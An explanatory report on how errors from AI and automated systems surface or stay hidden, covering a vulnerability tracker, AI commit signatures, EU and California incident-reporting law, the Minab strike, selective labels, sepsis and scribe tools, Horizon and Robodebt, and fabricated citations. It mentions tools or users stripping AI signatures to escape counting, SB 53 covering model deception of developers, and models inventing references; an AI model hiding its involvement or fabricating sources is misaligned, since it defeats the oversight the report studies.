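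A later version of the dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 cases among 46,831 advisories and covers the period to 24 March. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian article from July or later, gives the same total and end date, so the tracker doesn't show whether the steep rise in early 2026 continued.

The 78 cases make up about 0.17% of the advisories, but that isn't the share of security flaws that AI caused. The lab can trace a flaw only if it can find the fix, and it had fixes for just 24% of advisories, or about 11,200. It confirmed an AI tool in about 0.7% of those. The tracker also misses AI code without a signature, closed-source programs, and flaws that nobody has found or published.

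Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. His main example in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* is OpenClaw, an open-source project that relied heavily on AI-written code. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because the project's authors had removed most of the AI signatures.

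OpenClaw is an unusual project, and nobody knows how many of its flaws were in AI-written code, so it can't provide a precise multiplier. The estimate may also be too low. If it corrects only for missing signatures, and AI flaws are just as common among the advisories without a known fix, the total would be another four times higher.

Zhao also argues that the low count "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality". Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so he thinks AI would have to be "orders of magnitude" safer than human programmers to have introduced so few flaws.

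The tracker does have blind spots, but the comparison also ignores the age of the code. Many flaws published in 2025 and early 2026 were presumably in code written before AI agents became common. If people take years to find a typical security flaw, AI tools could write 4% of new code, introduce flaws as often as humans do and still account for far less than 4% of current advisories. The low count is therefore poor evidence that AI code is safe, but we also can't use it to work out how many AI flaws the tracker has missed.

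### Why a tool that signs its work can look worse

Claude Code introduced 27 of the 35 flaws that the tracker confirmed for March, compared with four for GitHub Copilot. This is partly because so many people were using Claude Code. But Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code also "always leaves a signature", while the suggestions that Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace. Users can in fact remove Claude's signature, though most apparently don't.

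Suppose two equally popular tools each introduce 100 security flaws, but one signs 90% of its work and the other 10%. If the tracker finds every signed flaw, it will count 90 for the first tool and 10 for the second. If the first tool's supplier then halves the tool's flaws, the tracker will still count 45, more than four times the rival's total. The supplier could lower its count much more easily by turning signatures off.

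The bias can also make a tool look better. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for AI traces in commits linked to security advisories. These commits are often the fixes. They found 469 advisories with such a trace, after excluding 29 in which the apparent AI tool was probably a person with the same name. Claude was the most common tool, followed by Copilot and Cursor. Claude therefore tops both this list and the list of tools that introduce flaws. Someone who saw only one list could easily conclude that Claude was unusually careless or unusually helpful.

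A fairer comparison would divide each tool's confirmed flaws by its signed commits. In the example, a tool that signs 90% of its work has 90% of its flaws and 90% of its commits counted, so the signing rate cancels out. This works only if developers are equally likely to remove the signature from good code and bad code, and it can't be done for a tool that never signs anything.

Of the 469 advisories that Segal and colleagues found, 448 had a commit that directly credited an AI agent. For the other 21, the only evidence of AI involvement was a configuration or instruction file in the project, which might have had nothing to do with the security fix. Someone who ignored this distinction could blame an AI tool for a flaw, or praise it for a repair, just because the project used it.

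### What the law requires

Outside software, companies usually decide what to record about AI use. New laws in the European Union and California limit that choice, though most of the EU's record-keeping requirements haven't taken effect.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the results so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

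These rules mostly help show whether an AI was involved. They don't require a chatbot's owner to keep each conversation or check whether an answer was correct. A mark in a file can also be lost when someone copies the text into an email. Organisations must disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Plausible-looking errors can pass such a review, so they may reach readers without a label.

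The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities can demand access to the provider's logs. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems introduced before those dates fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

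Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, puts the deadline at two to 15 days, depending on the incident. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), an announcement of draft guidance, lists early detection of risks among the aims of this reporting.

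The duty to report has formally applied since August 2026, but providers probably have little to report under it until December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements for them. A separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office has covered the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

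California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injuries resulting from loss of control over a model or theft of one, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The public can also submit reports.

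| Duty | Applies from | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|
| EU: tell people they are using a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | The user |
| EU: mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Anyone with suitable detection software |
| EU: keep logs from high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products | The companies that hold them, and authorities on request |
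| EU: report serious incidents with high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice | National authorities |
| EU: report serious incidents with the most powerful models | 2 August 2025 | The EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California: report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 | State officials, with anonymised summaries for the public from 2027 |

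Reporting duties depend on someone noticing the harm and suspecting the AI. Under the EU's rules, a provider must report once it has established that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, a serious incident. The thresholds also exclude most of the errors discussed in this report. For example, Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody and probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in California.

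Six months is also too short a time to keep logs if errors take longer to surface. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the median recall of an AI medical device came 458 days after approval. A company that kept each log for only six months would by then have lost the records from the device's first nine months on the market. An injured patient could ask a court to order disclosure under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but the company couldn't produce logs that no longer exist. Six months is the minimum, so a company can keep its logs longer, and other laws may require it to.

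### How often people disclose AI use

Rules requiring people to disclose AI use seem to work poorly when nobody can easily check compliance. Some of the best evidence comes from academic publishing. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted an AI policy, and most of these policies required disclosure. They also searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed any AI use.

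The 0.1% is a share of all the papers, including those whose authors didn't use AI. If a fifth of the authors had used it, the disclosure rate among them would still be only about 0.5%. Some authors may have used AI only to correct their grammar and thought that this didn't count.

The American Association for Cancer Research, a journal publisher, requires every author who submits a paper to state whether they used AI, and it got more disclosure. It ran a text detector on its submissions and estimated that 23% of the abstracts it received in 2024 contained AI-generated text. Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of authors who had used AI disclosed it. Detectors can misjudge individual abstracts, but they would have to be wrong about most of them to explain a gap this large.

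Software projects have a similar problem. Horikawa and colleagues note that in a widely used set of pull requests, 5% of the 6,618 labelled as human contained explicit signs of an AI agent. The contributors hadn't hidden these signs, but the researchers who labelled the set had looked for them in a different place.

### The incentive to stay silent

People have some reason not to disclose AI use, because others may trust them less if they do. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations, including professors, job applicants, designers and investment funds, that had or hadn't said they used AI. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed it less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and changing the wording didn't remove the effect. The effect was weaker, but still present,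 among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

The experiments also suggest a reason to disclose AI use, because trust fell even further when someone else revealed it. Suppose a client's trust in a consultant falls 10 points if the consultant discloses AI use and 20 points if someone else exposes it. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. A programmer who removes an AI signature probably faces a much lower risk than that, because detectors perform so badly on unsigned code. A company could discourage concealment by punishing it severely, but it would still need to catch some of the people who do it.

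Suspicion can also fall on people who disclose very little. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contributor to an open-source media player who submitted a change that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. The commits carried no signature, and no record could settle whether the contributor was telling the truth. A reliable log would have helped if the claim was true, but if it was false, the case shows why someone might want to hide AI use from a sceptical maintainer.

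If lower trust in a labeled report makes readers check it more carefully, they will find more of its errors. But Schilke and Reimann measured trust in people who used AI, not how often anyone found mistakes in their work. A label also becomes less useful as AI use spreads. A manager can give extra attention to one report in ten, but if nine in ten are labeled, the manager needs another way to choose which ones to check.

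### What logs cost in privacy

Investigators can learn more from a log than from a label, but a log is also much more intrusive. To work out how a chatbot came to recommend the wrong dose, an investigator may need the patient's entire conversation, including symptoms the patient hasn't told anyone else about. That record could harm the patient if a hacker or an employer obtained it.

A company may also keep conversations that people thought they had deleted. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased, because publishers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

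Strict privacy rules can make bugs harder to find, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. Letting users choose to send in a conversation is a reasonable compromise, but it covers only the errors they notice.

Companies that don't keep every conversation in readable form could still record the time, the model version and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. A customer who had saved a chatbot's answer could then prove that it came from the company, because the same text always produces the same code. The hash wouldn't reveal the conversation as long as the text was too long and varied to guess. But it wouldn't help a customer who hadn't saved the answer, or an investigator searching for similar errors.

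For that kind of search, a company could keep full logs for a random sample of conversations, remove names and restrict who can read them. Keeping 1% would expose far fewer people and still preserve about 100 examples of an error that occurred 10,000 times. But the company would have only a 1% chance of having the log for any particular victim. Measuring an error rate takes much less data than explaining each failure, so sampling may be right for a recipe assistant but wrong for software that recommends drug doses.

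### The school in Minab

The AI's part in a terrible mistake can remain in dispute even when everyone knows the mistake happened. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled Palantir system that helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

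Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

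These accounts may be compatible. If an old database listed the school as a military site, the software may have passed on that listing accurately, and a person may have approved the target. The software could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. Logs could show whether Maven recommended the school, what information it used and how long anyone spent reviewing the target. The military presumably holds any such logs. The public hasn't seen them, and apparently neither has Anthropic's chief executive. Even complete logs wouldn't show whether officers working without the software would have noticed that the intelligence was outdated.

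## Decisions whose alternative outcome is never seen

A complete log can show what an AI system recommended and what people did about it, but not what would have happened if they had decided differently. When a lender turns someone down, there is no loan to repay, so the lender never learns whether the rejection was a mistake.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome someone wants to predict, such as whether a borrower repays, and it is selective because an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the problem arises in fields from criminal justice to diagnosis. A judge, for example, can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only by releasing the defendant. *From Biased Selective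 Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on it in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and an AI model approves 600, of whom 30 default. Now suppose a fault, such as misreading a common type of payslip, makes the model reject 100 of those 600. If these 100 people are as reliable as the other 500, 95 of them would have repaid.

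| | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 500 |
| Approved and defaulted | 30 | 25 |
| Default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Rejected | 400 | 500 |
| Rejected but would have repaid (nobody sees this) | 240 | 335 |

The lender loses 95 good customers because of the fault, and its default rate stays the same. If the fault appeared suddenly, the lender might notice that approvals had fallen by a sixth, but if it was there from the start, 500 approvals would look normal.

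A fault can even make the loans look safer. If ten of the 100 would have defaulted instead of five, rejecting all 100 would cut the default rate from 5% to 4%. If each repaid loan earns £500 and each default costs £2,000, the lender would also lose £25,000 in profit.

The lender does find out about the people it wrongly approves, because they default. This feedback pushes it towards caution even when it is already too cautious. Testing the model on past borrowers won't correct this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresented their accuracy for all applicants. Retraining on approved borrowers may not help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in the worst case, one round of this retraining produces a model as far from the right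 one as any two possible models can be.

Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference". The estimates usually rely on approved applicants who look similar. But if the model has misread someone's payslip, the estimate will be based on the wrong borrowers and will repeat the error.

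### Job applicants and patients

An employer has the same problem and usually fewer cases to learn from. Suppose a company uses AI to choose ten people from 500 applicants, and eight of them do well. If 80% of the applicants would have done well, choosing at random would have been just as good on average. The company can't tell whether the AI did better than that, because it never sees the other 490 applicants at work. The applicants can't tell either, and few collect as much evidence as Derek Mobley, who sued Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications.

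*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never come about. A hospital that sends home a patient with chest pain could still learn from a later test whether the patient has a blocked artery, but a lender has no way to learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

Without that test, the hospital learns of its mistake only if the patient comes back. Suppose it sends 1,000 patients home, 20 of them have a heart attack within a month, and eight of those return to the same hospital. Its records would show an error rate of 0.8%, although the true rate is 2%.

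Some medical decisions also make a prediction look right. If doctors expect an unconscious patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, experts guess what would have happened in uncertain cases. The paper describes their guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful.

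### When experience teaches judgement

Having an experienced person review the AI's recommendation is an obvious safeguard, but whether it helps depends on what that person's experience has taught them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), examines when people can trust professional intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, whose intuition was often excellent, while Kahneman was known for demonstrating how badly intuition can fail. They expected to disagree, but agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the situation offers reliable clues and people have had enough opportunity to learn them.

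Both conditions hold for a fire commander, who soon finds out whether a building collapses. They often don't hold for people who select others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among personnel selectors, college admissions officers and court judges. A likely reason, which Collins gives in *Expertise*, is that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out.

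People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had a talent for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease, and each new case made him look more perceptive.

Confidence in a judgement is weak evidence that it is right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained confident in each new one. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, not how good it is. They were writing about human intuition, but their point is worrying for anyone who reviews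 AI output, because a language model can easily misread a CV and still write a consistent account of the candidate. A recruiter with 20 years of experience but almost no feedback may be poor at spotting the error.

### Epic's sepsis tool

A poor tool can stay in use even in a field full of experts, as one hospital alarm for sepsis shows. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

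In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

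Staff would have noticed the false alarms. Missed cases were much harder to spot, because doctors who diagnosed sepsis themselves had little reason to ask whether the software should have warned them. The researchers found the misses by starting from the patients who had sepsis rather than from the alerts.

A second Michigan study, in 2024, suggested that the original model was often detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. A hospital that included the later scores would have thought the model was better at predicting sepsis than it was.

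Epic released a revised version in 2022, changing the model's definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results are therefore weak evidence about the current version. The revision supports the optimistic view that feedback exposes errors, since a correction for many hospitals followed outside criticism. But it came after years of use, and it took researchers with access to tens of thousands of records to show what was wrong.

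### Notes that outlive the conversation

AI scribes create a similar problem. A doctor can compare a draft note with the conversation, but once the recording is gone, the note may be the only evidence of what anyone said. A clinician's slides for the National Academies describe a visit that ended in a decision to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Another doctor reading that note would have had no reason to doubt it.

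In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, producing 565 notes. The AI model Claude Opus 5 proposed 13,678 possible errors in them. Claude and an OpenAI model then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important enough to check, and a third model settled disagreements. After this, 618 remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to real patient records might have avoided, the share was 24.8%.

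Many of the errors looked like ordinary notes. One scribe recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. Two recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. When a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, one note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

The exact error rate is unreliable, as Fox and colleagues stress. The same model upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors in a sample when told to review them strictly and 79.0% when told to review them leniently. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample, but both also accepted every rejected error they were shown in those tests. Either the strict count was too low or clinicians tend to agree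 with whatever a checker flags. Fox runs Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI.

Doctors make mistakes in notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. A Veterans Health Administration study described by UW Medicine (2026) compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on five standard visits, and the AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality.

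None of these studies shows how many errors doctors correct before signing. CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario's health ministry gave accuracy relatively little weight when choosing AI scribes, though the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the province's test results apply only to tools in use through summer 2025.

An AI scribe's note is easiest to check while the recording exists. Lee Schwamm, a doctor at Yale, says in ConsultantLive's *AI scribes help reduce burnout with Lee Schwamm, MD* that some tools can trace each phrase to the transcript or audio. But IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that most US healthcare institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and many never receive the audio. Physicians Practice (2026) adds that the vendor holds the audio, transcript and draft. To limit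 the privacy risk, a hospital could keep only a random sample of recordings and have someone compare them with the notes.

### What medical device reports catch

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if the malfunction recurred. This reporting works best when another source contradicts the device. For example, a laboratory can check the results of the glucose monitor and the microbe-identification system that dominated the reports Babic and colleagues studied.

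Device reporting works much less well when software fails to give a warning. If software misses a patient's sepsis and the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis. Some software also falls outside the reporting rules, because US law doesn't count many administrative and record-keeping programs as medical devices. Vendors have generally sold AI scribes as this kind of program, so a wrong drug in a scribe's note may never lead to a device report, even if someone notices it.

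### Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS

In three public scandals, the people harmed by a computer system knew something was wrong and said so. None of the systems used a language model. Horizon was accounting software, Robodebt relied on a simple calculation, and Michigan's MiDAS applied programmed rules to unemployment claims.

| System | Began | First complaints | Official recognition | People harmed |
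|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, UK | September 1999 | Almost at once | 2019, in court | Over 14,000 compensated by September 2026 |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 trial; full scale in 2016 | By late 2016 | November 2019, in court | About 433,000 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | By 2014 | 2017, after a state review | About 40,000 |

Horizon sometimes showed losses at Post Office branches that had never happened. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that the system could produce false losses. One subpostmaster told Computer Weekly that Fujitsu had reproduced a bug he reported but said it wouldn't warn anyone else. Subpostmasters who complained were told that nobody else had the problem. Proving that Horizon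 was at fault would have taken expertise in IT or forensic accounting, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

Robodebt compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual tax records. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Robodebt spread the earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, so the person seemed to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. People often had to find payslips several years old to disprove the debt.

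MiDAS looked for discrepancies in unemployment claims and sent people questions about them, often through online accounts they no longer used. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. When the state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, 93% were wrong.

In all three cases, the first two of the five steps from error to correction succeeded, because the errors had consequences and the victims observed them. The third step, recognition, failed because officials treated the computer's output as evidence against the person complaining. Like the typhoid doctor, the officials also produced some of the evidence that seemed to prove them right. Many subpostmasters covered the false losses with their own money, which made the accounts balance, and people who paid debts they didn't owe looked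 as if they had owed them.

The inquiry concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that Horizon could be wrong, so honest but misplaced trust doesn't explain everything. In their case, the chain failed at the last step because they could have acted and didn't.

### All three came out

An optimist can fairly reply that all three errors came to light and led to redress, even though the victims had little power and the institutions resisted. Horizon claimants had received about £1,731 million by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is an average of about £124,000 each. Australia agreed in 2020 to refund hundreds of thousands of debts and in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Michigan settled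 a class action for $20 million in 2022.

This is evidence that large injustices are hard to hide forever, but official recognition took about 20 years for Horizon and about three for each of the others. The Post Office kept prosecuting people until 2013, four years after Computer Weekly reported subpostmasters' complaints. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that 13 people may have killed themselves. The inquiry notes that some died before a court quashed their convictions. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that in late November 2026 the inquiry's final report was still unpublished and police were still preparing their files for prosecutors.

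These errors were also comparatively easy to expose, because a person who receives a demand for money they don't owe has a strong reason to object. NS&I, a British state-backed savings provider, instead paid some families too little after a customer died, because its searches sometimes missed some of the customer's accounts. The families were unlikely to complain about accounts they didn't know existed. LBC's *NS&I says more than £3m paid to estates so far* reports that the failure may have affected just under 30,300 estates, with up to £181.9 million in missed savings. A good borrower rejected by a faulty model is in a position more like that of these families than that of the subpostmasters.

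### Creating feedback where none arises

The cheapest remedy is often a random audit, which means checking a random sample of decisions whether or not anyone has complained. About nine out of ten randomly chosen MiDAS fraud findings would have turned out to be wrong. Even if only 5% of decisions were wrong, a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one error, by the rule of three. The auditor must check the original evidence, such as payslips, because rereading the computer's output would only repeat its mistake. Hospitals can audit their decisions by phoning or testing a random sample of the patients they sent home.

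An audit can't reveal whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a lender has to find out by approving a few applicants it would normally reject. Suppose the lender with the payslip fault approves 200 of its 500 rejected applicants at random. About 134 will repay and 66 will default, for a net loss of £65,000. But the fault will have affected about 40 of the 200, and about 38 of those (95%) will repay, compared with 60% of the rest. If the lender notices that the affected applicants share a type of payslip, it can find the fault. The fault costs the lender £37,500 for every 1,000 applicants, so fixing it would recover the loss from the test before the lender had dealt with another 2,000.

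Lenders sometimes get a version of this test without having to set it up. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that one loan officer may approve an applicant whom another would reject. If officers receive similar applicants, comparing their results can show how some of the applicants the stricter officer rejected would have done. A lender that replaces all its officers with one AI model loses this variation and would have to add randomness deliberately to get it back.

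Hiring unsuitable people as an experiment is expensive, but an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants its software had rejected, without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. This would catch misread CVs, though the interviewers may be poor judges of who would do well in the job.

Independent appeals help when people know that a decision was wrong, as the victims of all three scandals did. The person hearing the appeal must be free to doubt the computer and able to demand the evidence behind its output. The organisation must also treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider error. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member found in several cases that Robodebt's averaging couldn't prove a debt. The people who had brought those cases won, but the tribunal didn't publish the decisions and the government didn't appeal against them. The government kept using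 the same method against other people for more than two years.

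## Published research, expert advice and AI safety work

Unlike a false debt notice, a false statement in a research paper or a consultant's report may harm nobody in particular, and the people who rely on it may never test it. Science should catch such errors better than most fields do, because experts review papers before publication and other researchers can check them afterwards.

### Invented references in papers

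The best counts are of references to papers that don't exist. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. When a reference carried an identifying number, a program looked up the number and compared the title in the official record with the cited title. If they didn't match, the program searched four databases for the cited title and flagged the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. About 91% of the flagged references were actually fabricated.

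The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of these papers had only one or two, but in a paper on urinary surgery 18 of the 30 references were fake. The fake references fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

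In October 2026 the same team published an audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that the audit found 1,135 fabricated references in 619 papers, and that the rate in early 2026 was one paper in 435.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, give a much higher estimate of 146,932 invented references added to four large archives in 2025. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references in those archives. Some titles had always been impossible to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the share of unmatched titles from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the rise since then to AI.

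The two methods disagree widely even about the same archive, PubMed Central, which holds mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 works out to about one invented reference for every seven papers, while Topaz's rate for the end of that year was one for every 195. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that Topaz's team verified only references with an identifying number, about 97 million out of 126 million, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. Zhao and colleagues also covered references without a number, but they can't tell which individual references are invented, and anything other than invented references that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate.

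### What peer review removed

Peer review seems to remove few invented references from the papers that journals accept. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before journal review) through to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Moderators at arXiv, a large preprint site, also let through an estimated 78.8% of invented references, though their job doesn't include checking reference lists.

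Topaz's team found fabricated references about twice as often in medical preprints as in peer-reviewed articles. Both results could be right, because journals may reject many of the worst papers and leave the references unchanged in the ones they accept.

Expertise in AI didn't prevent the problem either. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. They found that nearly 300 accepted papers cited work that didn't exist.

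The newest models may be solving the problem of invented references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, in which recent models almost never invented them. But in September 2026 Topaz's team reported that 26 models had fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked to supply. The tests used different prompts and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Topaz also points out that many people use older models, and those models' errors will keep appearing in published papers for some time.

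### How long retraction takes

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes three retractions over invented references. A paper on fertility in Hong Kong was retracted two months after publication, one in the Journal of Medical Ethics after about eight months, and a commentary on the ageing brain in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences after just over nine. The commentary's writers had given Microsoft Copilot a list of identifying numbers to turn into formatted references. Most of the references it produced were to papers that nobody could find.

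Retractions in general take longer. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median of 18 months, with 31% of papers taking more than three years. The typical delay in rheumatology hasn't clearly changed since 2000. For research on brain and nervous system tumours, *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports a median of about 2.2 years.

Publishers also differ in how quickly they retract papers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found median delays ranging from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering publisher, to 1,568 days at PLoS, a science publisher. A short median doesn't necessarily mean that a publisher is good at finding subtle errors, because publishers sometimes retract hundreds of papers together. One incident accounted for 98.3% of retractions at the computing society ACM.

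It is unclear whether honest mistakes take longer to correct than misconduct. In rheumatology, papers with data errors were retracted after a median of 13 months, and papers involving misconduct after 18 months. But *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports the opposite, with an average of 2.33 years for honest errors and 1.42 years for misconduct. Mass retractions in 2023 account for much of that difference.

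The undiscovered-error bias affects all of these delays, especially those in the three AI cases, since a paper from September 2025 couldn't have taken three years to retract by now. Most of the affected papers also haven't been retracted. When Topaz's team finished its biomedical audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Publishers had retracted two of the 619 in science and engineering. Many of those papers may deserve a correction rather than a retraction, because one false reference needn't affect the result. But some publishers may not have known about the errors, which would mean the errors went undetected until somebody ran a program to look for them.

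### Why false reasoning is harder to expose

Like a court citation, a reference is easy to look up, and a program can check every one in a paper without understanding the subject. Anyone named as an author of an invented paper can also recognise the error at once. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an automatic notice that a dental journal had cited him for a work he didn't recognise.

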